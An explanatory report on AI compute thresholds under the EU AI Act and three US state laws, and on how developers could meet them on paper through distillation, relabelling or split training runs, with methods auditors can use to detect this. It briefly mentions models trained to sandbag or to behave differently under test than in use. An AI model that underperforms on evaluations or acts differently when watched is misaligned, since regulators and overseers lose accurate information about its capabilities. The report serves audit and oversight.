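# How AI safety requirements can be met on paper with substituted inputs, and how auditors can detect it

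## What input substitution is and which AI rules it affects

Volkswagen fitted cars with "defeat devices" that lowered their emissions during tests. The cars passed the regulators' tests but polluted more on the road than their test results indicated. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) treats the scandal as a precedent for AI, since a developer could likewise tune a model to behave differently in tests than in use.

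Input substitution, in AI regulation, means presenting an input that looks compliant in place of the one a rule requires, so that the rule doesn't achieve its purpose. An input is anything used to build or release an AI system that a regulator can ask about, such as computation, the chips that perform it, a safety test, or a filter against misuse. Substitution takes three forms. *Renting* is using an input that someone else holds, as when a company trains a cheap model on answers from another company's expensive one. *Relabelling* is describing an input as something else, such as calling a commercial project research. *Swapping* is replacing the input that was checked with another, as when a developer submits one model for testing and releases a different one, or when an inspector finds replica servers in place of the declared chips.

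### Why rules attach to inputs

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. Training adjusts the weights step by step to improve the answers. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as they go. They also keep changing a model after the main training run, through fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards wanted behaviour). Two checkpoints with the same product name can therefore behave differently.

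Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Those duties often concern two further inputs, evaluations and safeguards. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A safeguard is a measure that limits harmful use or behaviour, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering what goes in or comes out, or monitoring how people use it.

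Waiting to punish harm after it happens is an unattractive alternative, because the Californian, New York and Illinois laws described below concern single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Inputs can be measured earlier. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, is unusually explicit about what makes a good trigger. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria because a developer has to plan its chips and electricity in advance, but less well on the third because the developer holds most of the records.

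An early measure doesn't fully match the purpose of the law that uses it. The laws are about dangerous ability, but compute measures effort, which is only loosely connected to that ability. Yew and colleagues note that compute has been widely criticized as a haphazard proxy for risk, and they point to smaller models that perform as well as larger ones. Evaluations and safeguards have the same weakness, because a developer can choose an easy test for its model to pass, and a safeguard can be in place without stopping anything.

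Firms have a financial reason to use the gap. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise the development costs of affected projects by up to 17%. Heavy fines also discourage open breaches, so the cheapest course may be to follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU AI Act uses two compute figures, and neither is a strict cutoff. According to the European Commission, a model is likely to count as a general-purpose AI model if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters (roughly the same as weights) on a large dataset. The figure is only indicative, so a model above it may not count if it lacks generality,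 and a model below it may count if it handles a wide range of tasks well. The Commission set out this criterion in guidelines that are not legally binding. It will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP of cumulative compute. The law presumes that a model above this threshold matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". This means a risk of significant impact on the EU market through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that its model lacks such capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from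 when the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

A separate rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's interpretation, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP of further training, which is also the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission set the one-third threshold high to spare most developers who build on existing models.

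Three American states set a training-compute threshold ten times the higher of the EU's two. California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) writes the same definition into that state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats it. All three count the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

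| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports; published safety framework for large developers | 1 January 2026 |
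| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ operations | As in California, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Disclosure statement from large developers; their safety framework and independent audit follow later | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines only on 2 August 2026, and providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's annual audit requirement as the first such mandate in the United States.

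Few models are currently large enough for the state laws to cover. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) put the number above 10²⁶ operations at a handful in July 2026, with analysts projecting about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. The pending FRONTIER Act would also apply to developers training above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and its sponsors are rewriting it so that more protective state laws would survive. If it passes in that form, the same threshold will apply at both the state and federal levels. By contrast, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review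 of frontier models with no compute threshold. According to Crowell & Moring, the director of the National Security Agency chooses which models the review covers.

### What the state definitions leave out

New York nearly closed one route to substitution, distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation lets a developer obtain much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Most of the compute is counted toward the stronger model, which may be another developer's or the developer's own earlier model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature first passed, counted a distilled model as a frontier model if the stronger model was a frontier model and the compute used to train the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

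The amended law omits that clause. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the amendments then aligned New York's law with California's. None of the three state definitions now mentions distillation or lists the teacher's training compute among the operations to be counted.

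The loss matters less than it seems to, though, because the original duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A small company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would have owned a frontier model but had no duties under the original text. The clause would mainly have applied to big developers releasing cheaper models derived from big ones, a practice still common enough that an auditor would want it covered.

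The definitions of who is regulated leave another loophole. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to do so. Suppose a company lightly fine-tunes a model that another firm trained above that threshold. The modified model's total compute exceeds the threshold, but on a literal reading the company has not itself used that much and so owes no reports. An auditor who sees only the total will miss this, so the record has to show who performed each part of the work.

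The rules for evaluations are looser still. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standard for its disclosures and requires developers only to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risk. The law holds developers to the frameworks they write themselves, so a weak evaluation complies if the framework permits it. The EU requires more. Evaluations must use standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

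### Avoision and where to look for it

Legal scholars use *avoision* to mean conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. Yew and colleagues applied the idea to the EU AI Act. Their taxonomy includes a behaviour only if it complies with the letter of the Act, goes against its intent in some way, and makes economic sense for the firm. The taxonomy groups these behaviours into three tiers by the part of the law a firm would use.

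The *scope* tier covers attempts to stay outside the Act altogether. A firm might add a human reviewer or a layer of conventional software on top of an AI system and claim that the result no longer meets the Act's definition of an "AI system". But people tend to over-rely on AI advice, and the risk may be unchanged. The firm might also run the system outside the EU and send only a processed result into it. The paper cites a precedent from agriculture. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to obtain similar crops that the rules did not cover.

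*Exemptions* are the next tier. The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research and places lighter duties on open-source models that pose no systemic risk. A firm could label commercial work as research, or release a model as "open" while withholding the documentation or attaching restrictive terms. New York's law similarly exempts accredited universities in the state that are engaged in academic research.

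In the *categories* tier, a firm accepts that the law applies but aims for a lighter class of duties. It might present a high-risk education product as a general-purpose model with many uses, or describe its product's intended purpose so narrowly that the customer becomes the responsible party. It might also engage in benchmark shopping, which means choosing tests on which a model looks less capable so that it does not appear to pose systemic risk. Another tactic is what the paper calls FLOP-gaming. This includes using a model above the compute threshold to distill one below it, and spreading training over so many devices that the total becomes hard to measure and the developer can plausibly plead ignorance.

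Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision in practice under the Act, because the law was new and firms were still working out their response. They therefore relied on precedents from other fields and jurisdictions. Several of the attempts in those precedents failed. Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data should not reach conduct on its remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case. Defendants who pleaded the experimental-use exemption in American patent law while pursuing revenue also lost. The taxonomy is a good list of places for auditors to look, but it doesn't show how often they will find avoision there.

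Avoision also overlaps only partly with substitution. Some avoision involves no substituted input, as when a firm uses the research exemption to keep scarce talent away from competitors. And much substitution is plain fraud, which the paper's criteria for avoision exclude. The paper's example of "sandbagging", in which a developer trains a model to underperform on tests, is a borderline case. The paper compares it to Volkswagen's conduct, which was unlawful. A developer that reported sandbagged results in California would risk violating SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

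### Lawful design, avoision and fraud

Chip exports are the clearest case of lawfully designing a product to fall below a limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing performance with links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia sold both chips openly with these specifications. In October 2023 the government revised the rule to drop the link-speed condition and cover both chips.

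In that episode, an inspector who measured an A800 would have found what Nvidia declared, and the chip was legal to export until the rule changed. Whether it was also avoision depends on how one reads the rule's purpose. Nvidia complied with that purpose if it was to deny China fast links between chips, but the chips undercut it if it was to deny China the means to train advanced models. The revision suggests that officials held the second view. Fixing the limit was up to the people who wrote it, and they did so within a year.

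*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports unproven allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted advanced chips to China. If they are true, the chips were over the limit and someone concealed where they went or who used them. That would be evasion, which is different from redesigning a product.

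Whether a developer's conduct is avoision or fraud depends on what it states and what it knows. All three state laws ban false or misleading statements, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. An undercount of training compute can be an honest mistake, a reading of an unclear rule, or a lie. The number on the form is the same in each case, so an auditor needs the working papers behind it to tell which it is.

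Staying below a threshold may, however, be exactly what lawmakers intended. The opening findings of SB 53 state a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A company that trains a smaller model and therefore owes no report is using the law as intended. Yew and colleagues concede that loopholes may be inherent in written legislation and that exploiting them sometimes produces socially useful innovation. A threshold that pushed developers toward smaller, less capable models would arguably do some good.

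The reply holds as long as low compute goes with low capability. It is weaker for distilled models, because a model whose declared compute is accurate may still be nearly as capable as one above the threshold. California's legislators recognized this difficulty in a further finding in SB 53, which acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. The EU can address the problem directly because it has the power to designate a model by its capabilities, but the three state definitions contain nothing similar. A distilled model below 10²⁶ operations is therefore not a violation in California. The auditor can still usefully record the model's origin and capabilities, so that whoever reviews the definition can see what it misses.

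### What an auditor asks of a declared input

Four questions apply to any declared input, whether it is a compute total, a chip, an evaluation or a safeguard.

The chips listed on an inventory may not exist, and the only trace of a safety test may be a sentence in a report. Published documents seldom show whether such inputs are real, because all three state laws let developers redact them to protect trade secrets and security. The version to ask for is the unredacted one, which the developer must keep for five years.

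A reported figure can be true but cover only part of the work. The state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the compute total, so a total that stops at the end of the main training run is wrong. Revenue can be incomplete in the same way if it leaves out affiliates. A developer that reports $400 million on its own may exceed $500 million when companies under common control are included.

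To check whether a system is correctly classified, the auditor compares its label with what the developer does. The two conflict when a "research" model serves paying customers, or when a "minor modification" used 40% of the original training compute. Most of the avoision in Yew and colleagues' taxonomy involves classification. This is the only one of the auditor's checks that depends more on law than on measurement.

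An evaluation describes one checkpoint on one date, and a developer can switch off a safeguard the day after an inspection, so neither check shows that what was examined is still in place. The statutes only partly address this. New York requires a large developer to renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially or the model changes owners. California requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model but does not define the phrase, and a large developer sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a modification qualifies.

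## Counting training compute without omissions

Developers calculate their own compute totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on these self-reported figures and that none has an independent technical way to verify them. An auditor with access to a developer's files can check the total, because training leaves one set of records about the model and another about the chips, and the auditor can estimate the total separately from each.

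### Two ways to estimate the total

The architecture-based estimate starts from the model. It is simplest for a "dense" language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four operations per parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk.

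The hardware-based estimate starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Ten thousand of them running for 28 days at 40% utilisation would perform about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so records showing that chip count, running time and utilisation would support a declared total of about that size.

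The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, provided that, in the provider's best judgement, the true total is within 30% of the reported figure. A declared 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be an honest estimate of a true total of 1.25 × 10²⁵. With that margin, the true total could exceed the threshold whenever the declared figure is above about 7.7 × 10²⁴, and in that range the assumptions behind the estimate matter more than the declared figure. The Commission expects providers to document those assumptions, the method and its uncertainties.

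### What a gap between the estimates means

Suppose the records show the 10,000 chips running for 34 days instead of 28. At the same utilisation, they would have performed about 1.16 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth more than the declared model and data would require. The developer may have left some data out of its token count, or restarted after a failure and counted only the successful attempt. It may also have used the chips for unrelated work during the six extra days. The utilisation figure may also be wrong, since at 33% the chips would have performed 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 34 days, which matches the declared model and data.

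Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer's documentation gives 370,000 hours on H100 chips, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation to reach 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35% the answer would be 4.6 × 10²³. An auditor should ask how the developer measured utilisation. Developers often derive it from the model's size and the tokens processed per second. The architecture-based formula relies on the same quantities, so agreement between its estimate and the one based on chip-hours is then weak evidence that either is correct. Electricity records and the chips' activity counters provide a more independent figure.

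An estimate based on peak speed can also be too low if it uses the peak for the wrong precision. An H100 runs about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Using the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run can therefore halve the total.

Sometimes the architecture-based figure is the larger one. This may be because chips are missing from the log, perhaps because the developer rented them elsewhere. The gap can also have an innocent explanation. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. If such a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates its compute twentyfold.

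A gap between the two estimates is therefore a reason to ask for an explanation, and its size indicates how much compute the explanation has to account for. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, list agreement between the two methods as one way to verify training compute, along with whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters. Auditors need those other measures for runs that a developer never declared, because they have no figures for those runs to put into either formula.

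### Synthetic data and other work outside the main run

Suppose next that another model, with one trillion parameters, wrote one trillion of the 8 trillion training tokens. Writing text requires only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That brings the total to 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over the EU threshold, although the trained model and its data are unchanged.

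The evidence for this work depends on where it took place. If the developer ran the larger model on its own cluster, the work could account for extra days like those in the 34-day record. There might be more than six extra days, since chips often run less efficiently when generating text than when training. If the developer bought the text from another company, its own logs will show no gap, but its accounts will show a bill. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens cost $10 million.

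Under the Commission's general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even if the provider discarded some of that data. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute for all 100. In the example above, keeping only one token in five would mean generating five trillion tokens, which would take 10²⁵ FLOP before any training begins. Compute used to produce merged or inherited weights also counts.

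The compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count, because such data may be indistinguishable from other public text. An auditor who finds synthetic data missing from the total should therefore check whether it was publicly accessible. Providers may also leave out the compute used for evaluations, for exploratory research that only produces lessons for the staff, and for repeating calculations to save memory. They do not have to count the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning, or the training of a teacher model used in distillation.

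Generating synthetic data rarely accounts for most of a model's training compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls a relatively extreme case in a post written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Adding 25% is still enough to move a model across the threshold if it started just below. The American state definitions do not mention synthetic data.

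### One lifecycle and an estimate in advance

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, the main run that builds its general abilities. The lifecycle includes everything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, before or after release. A developer therefore cannot restart the compute count by renaming each stage. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller variant of a larger model still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one did.

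That reading would limit the effect of excluding the teacher's training from the count, at least when teacher and student belong to the same provider, because the student might inherit the teacher's classification even though its own compute is low. But a student trained from scratch on a teacher's outputs has a large pre-training run of its own, and its provider could argue that a new lifecycle began with that run. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries of a model unclear, but they do not settle this case.

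Providers should estimate the cumulative total before pre-training starts, since they have to reserve chips by then. If the estimate meets the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. If it falls short, they must track actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. In the notification, providers give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it. Erben and colleagues likewise propose that committing resources to pre-training should trigger notification, and they call for more clarity on what counts as reasonable certainty that a model will exceed the threshold.

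The advance estimate is also useful to an auditor because the developer wrote and dated it before knowing how the run would end. If a developer planned for 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then declared 9.6 × 10²⁴, it needs to explain the difference, for example by showing that the run stopped early, and the explanation should match the training logs. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself designate the model and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

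These accounting rules may change, since the Commission has promised to review the guidelines when necessary and can alter the threshold by delegated act. Its FAQ still gave the same thresholds in April 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Act itself was amended during the year, so an auditor should work from the current text.

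### When someone else modifies the model

An outside company that modifies a model falls instead under the one-third rule described above. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that modifies this model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is equivalent to training on 5 trillion more tokens. This is a third of the original tokens because the number of parameters doesn't change.

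If the company cannot know or estimate the original model's compute, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. In the example, the limit would fall to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 80 billion tokens, which is about 60 times stricter than when the original compute is known.

The new provider's duties generally cover only the modification. If the original model was already classified as posing systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, so the new provider has more duties, including notifying the Commission.

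The rule can leave no company responsible for a model's total training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unrelated company trains it further with 2 × 10²⁴. The final model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, and the first does not have to count work done by others. Neither has to notify the Commission on the basis of that total. An auditor can detect this only by tracing which models the final one was built from and adding up the compute used at each stage.

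The one-third limit also looks high given how much a small amount of reinforcement learning can achieve. Epoch AI points to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That training used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, so a company that did the same to someone else's model would stay under the limit. The European Commission (2025) has published a study describing an approach that would instead judge modified models by changes in their behaviour. That would catch such a case, but a company could not know in advance whether the rule applied to it.

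### Four techniques that lower the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) analyses four techniques that preserve or improve a model's abilities while reducing the training compute that a law counts. The paper predates the EU guidelines, and its American examples concern an executive order that is no longer in force. Newer rules have closed some of the gaps it describes.

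A developer could train a model to just below a compute threshold, then continue training it and call the extra training fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or over several. They derived the figure from published scaling data, in which 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by about 2%. That is twice the random variation in the data, which makes it roughly the smallest improvement that can confidently be considered real. They would ignore fine-tuning below 15%, since it usually takes less than 1% of pre-training compute and is far too common to monitor.

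The EU and the three American states now count a developer's own fine-tuning regardless of its size, which seems the better choice. Epoch AI's best guess is that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 used less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. The score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 48% to 77%. Some of that gain came from letting the model work for longer on each answer, but a 15% floor would have left the extra training out of the count.

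**Model reuse** includes distillation and two related reinforcement learning methods, in which a new system learns from one that is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to about a factor of ten. They suggest that a law could cover a student model whenever its teacher exceeded the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. Alternatively, the law could divide the threshold by ten for models built through reuse, which would make it 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU.

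The factor of ten is a rough average of very different results. In one experiment, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, while another developer distilled a model with 50 times less compute than its teacher. According to the paper, most of these experiments were not designed to measure savings. Covering a student model because of its teacher avoids the need for a single factor, but the auditor must then know the teacher's compute, which a developer using a rival's model usually cannot supply.

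**Model expansion** means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. This uses 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. The proposed remedy is to lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or more cautiously to 2 × 10²⁴. The Commission's guidelines already require developers to count the compute used to train the inherited weights, so a developer may not declare only the last stage of training. However, the guidelines don't adjust for the compute that expansion saves.

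An auditor has to apply the formula to each stage separately. If a model had 50 billion parameters for its first 4 trillion tokens and 200 billion for the next 4 trillion, the two stages took 1.2 × 10²⁴ and 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a total of 6 × 10²⁴. Applying the final size to all 8 trillion tokens would overstate the total as 9.6 × 10²⁴.

**Inference** is the use of a trained model to produce answers. Spending 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on each answer can substitute for roughly 100 times more training compute, up to a limit. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. On their figures, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10¹⁴ operations per request instead of the usual 10¹¹ would be treated like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

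*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. Converting inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute would be hard, because whoever runs the model can change the amount of inference from one request to the next, and the conversion rate varies by task. In mathematics and coding, extra inference could save so much training compute that regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models. Using more inference does make every answer more expensive, which offers some protection. For now, an auditor can record how much inference the developer allows per request, but has no total to add it to.

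### Whether to count the teacher

Distillation causes the sharpest disagreement because the teacher's training can take so much compute. Suppose the trillion-parameter model in the synthetic-data example was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times the student's total of 1.16 × 10²⁵. The student counts as a model of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP depending on whether the total includes the teacher's training.

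Running the teacher also takes compute. In one common form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token, so the teacher has to process the whole training text. For 8 trillion tokens, that takes 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's exclusion covers only the teacher's training, so its general rule suggests that this compute counts, although the guidelines do not mention it explicitly.

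Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argued for compute thresholds in 2024, favour counting mainly pre-training. This is practical because pre-training is a large, planned run that leaves clear records. It also made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, also prefers a narrow count, one that leaves out discarded branches of development.

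*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) argues that narrow counts give developers an incentive to move work into exempt categories. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 had partly learned. However, DeepSeek had built R1 on V3's own base model, so adding the two totals would count that base twice.

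Their paper sets out seven principles. A developer should count all the compute a project uses, including compute used for the teacher model and failed attempts. It may leave out resources that others have made freely available. It may also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, if it can justify the exemption to an auditor. To stop developers from releasing a half-finished model and then treating it as a free resource, regulators could still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months.

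Developers may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but they should explain each estimate and exemption in an itemised report. The last two principles are that cost and compute should each trigger duties independently, and that regulators should regularly update both thresholds and the counting rules. A cost threshold helps when a developer buys text from a rival, because the invoice shows the price even though the compute used to produce the text is unknown.

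| Work | Commission guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Counts, unless the teacher was freely available |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded text | Counts |
| Training reward models | Does not count | Counts as part of the project |
| Failed experiments and discarded branches | Mostly do not count | Count, with a grey area for basic research |
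| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Counts |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Counts, because it changes the weights | Exempt if it only reduces risk |

The strict approach is better at preventing omissions, but it gives odd results for distillation. A teacher model may have 20 students, and its full training compute would then be counted 20 times. Each student would also have a higher total than its teacher, despite usually being weaker. Leaving the teacher out entirely, however, hides the main reason for the student's ability. An itemised report avoids the choice by listing the student's own compute separately from the teacher's identity and compute. Regulators can then apply whichever rule they adopt, and auditors have specific entries to verify.

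### Models below the threshold

In the EU, a model with a compute total below the threshold can still face the heavier duties, because the threshold is only a presumption about capabilities. The Commission can designate such a model using criteria in an annex to the Act, and the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

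The required level of ability rises as the leading models improve, so a model below 10²⁵ FLOP is caught this way only if it keeps pace with them. Its provider does not have to notify the Commission, because only the compute threshold and the rule for modified models currently trigger notification. The Commission therefore has to find highly capable models with low compute totals itself.

Providers above the threshold who argue that their models are less capable than the leading ones carry the burden of proof. They cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers a model to pose a risk even if good safeguards address it. If the Commission accepts an argument based on incorrect or misleading information, it can later reverse its decision.

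### Capability as evidence of an undercount

The number of declarations to check is growing. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The projections cited earlier put hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold in about 20 months. A fixed threshold that covers only the leading models today will soon cover many ordinary ones, so Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews.

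Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. When the guidelines appeared, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. An auditor who cannot examine every developer's records needs a way to choose which ones to examine.

A mismatch between a model's abilities and its declared compute may be a sign that some compute was left out. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* shows how to measure those abilities. It combines scores on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming into a statistically weighted measure and compares the result with a reference model. The study aims to identify highly capable models directly, but an auditor could use the same measure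 to find models that perform as if they were trained with five or ten times their declared compute.

A model that is more capable than its declared compute predicts is only weak evidence of an undercount. Better data, better training methods, or distillation that the rules exclude from the count can cause the same mismatch when the declared figure is correct. Even if o1's developer had declared its compute accurately, the model would have looked suspicious beside earlier models of similar compute. Access to tools raises scores without further training, and a model that has seen the test questions will appear more capable than it is. Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for this kind of screening, and the rate would probably change with each new training method.

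A mismatch helps the auditor choose whose records to examine and decide what to ask for. The auditor can ask for the sources of the training data, the identity of any teacher model, and the compute used in each stage after pre-training. If the answers account for the model's performance, the declaration stands, though in the EU the Commission may still designate the model based on its capabilities.

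## Finding training runs split across rented computers

Auditors cannot find a training run in a developer's files if the developer left it out. If the run used rented chips, though, the cloud provider has its own records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose using those records to find compute structuring, which means splitting or disguising computing work so that no single part appears to reach a threshold.

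The name comes from banking. Banks have to report large transactions, so a customer who wants to avoid a report may break one large payment into several small ones. Banks can detect this by adding up each customer's payments over time, and the same approach can work for computing. The legal total for a training run covers every stage of the developer's work, so splitting the run doesn't lower it. A developer that uses five providers and declares the sum has done nothing wrong. Splitting only hides the total from the providers, each of which sees one part.

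The parts of a training run also depend on each other, unlike small payments. Each part needs either the weights from the part before it or regular updates from the parts running alongside it, and providers can look for that traffic.

### What a cloud provider can see

A provider knows from the booking how many machines of each type a customer has reserved and for how long. To keep its equipment running, it also measures traffic between machines, data entering and leaving the cluster, and electricity use. Some providers record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Customer files hold names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and times of access.

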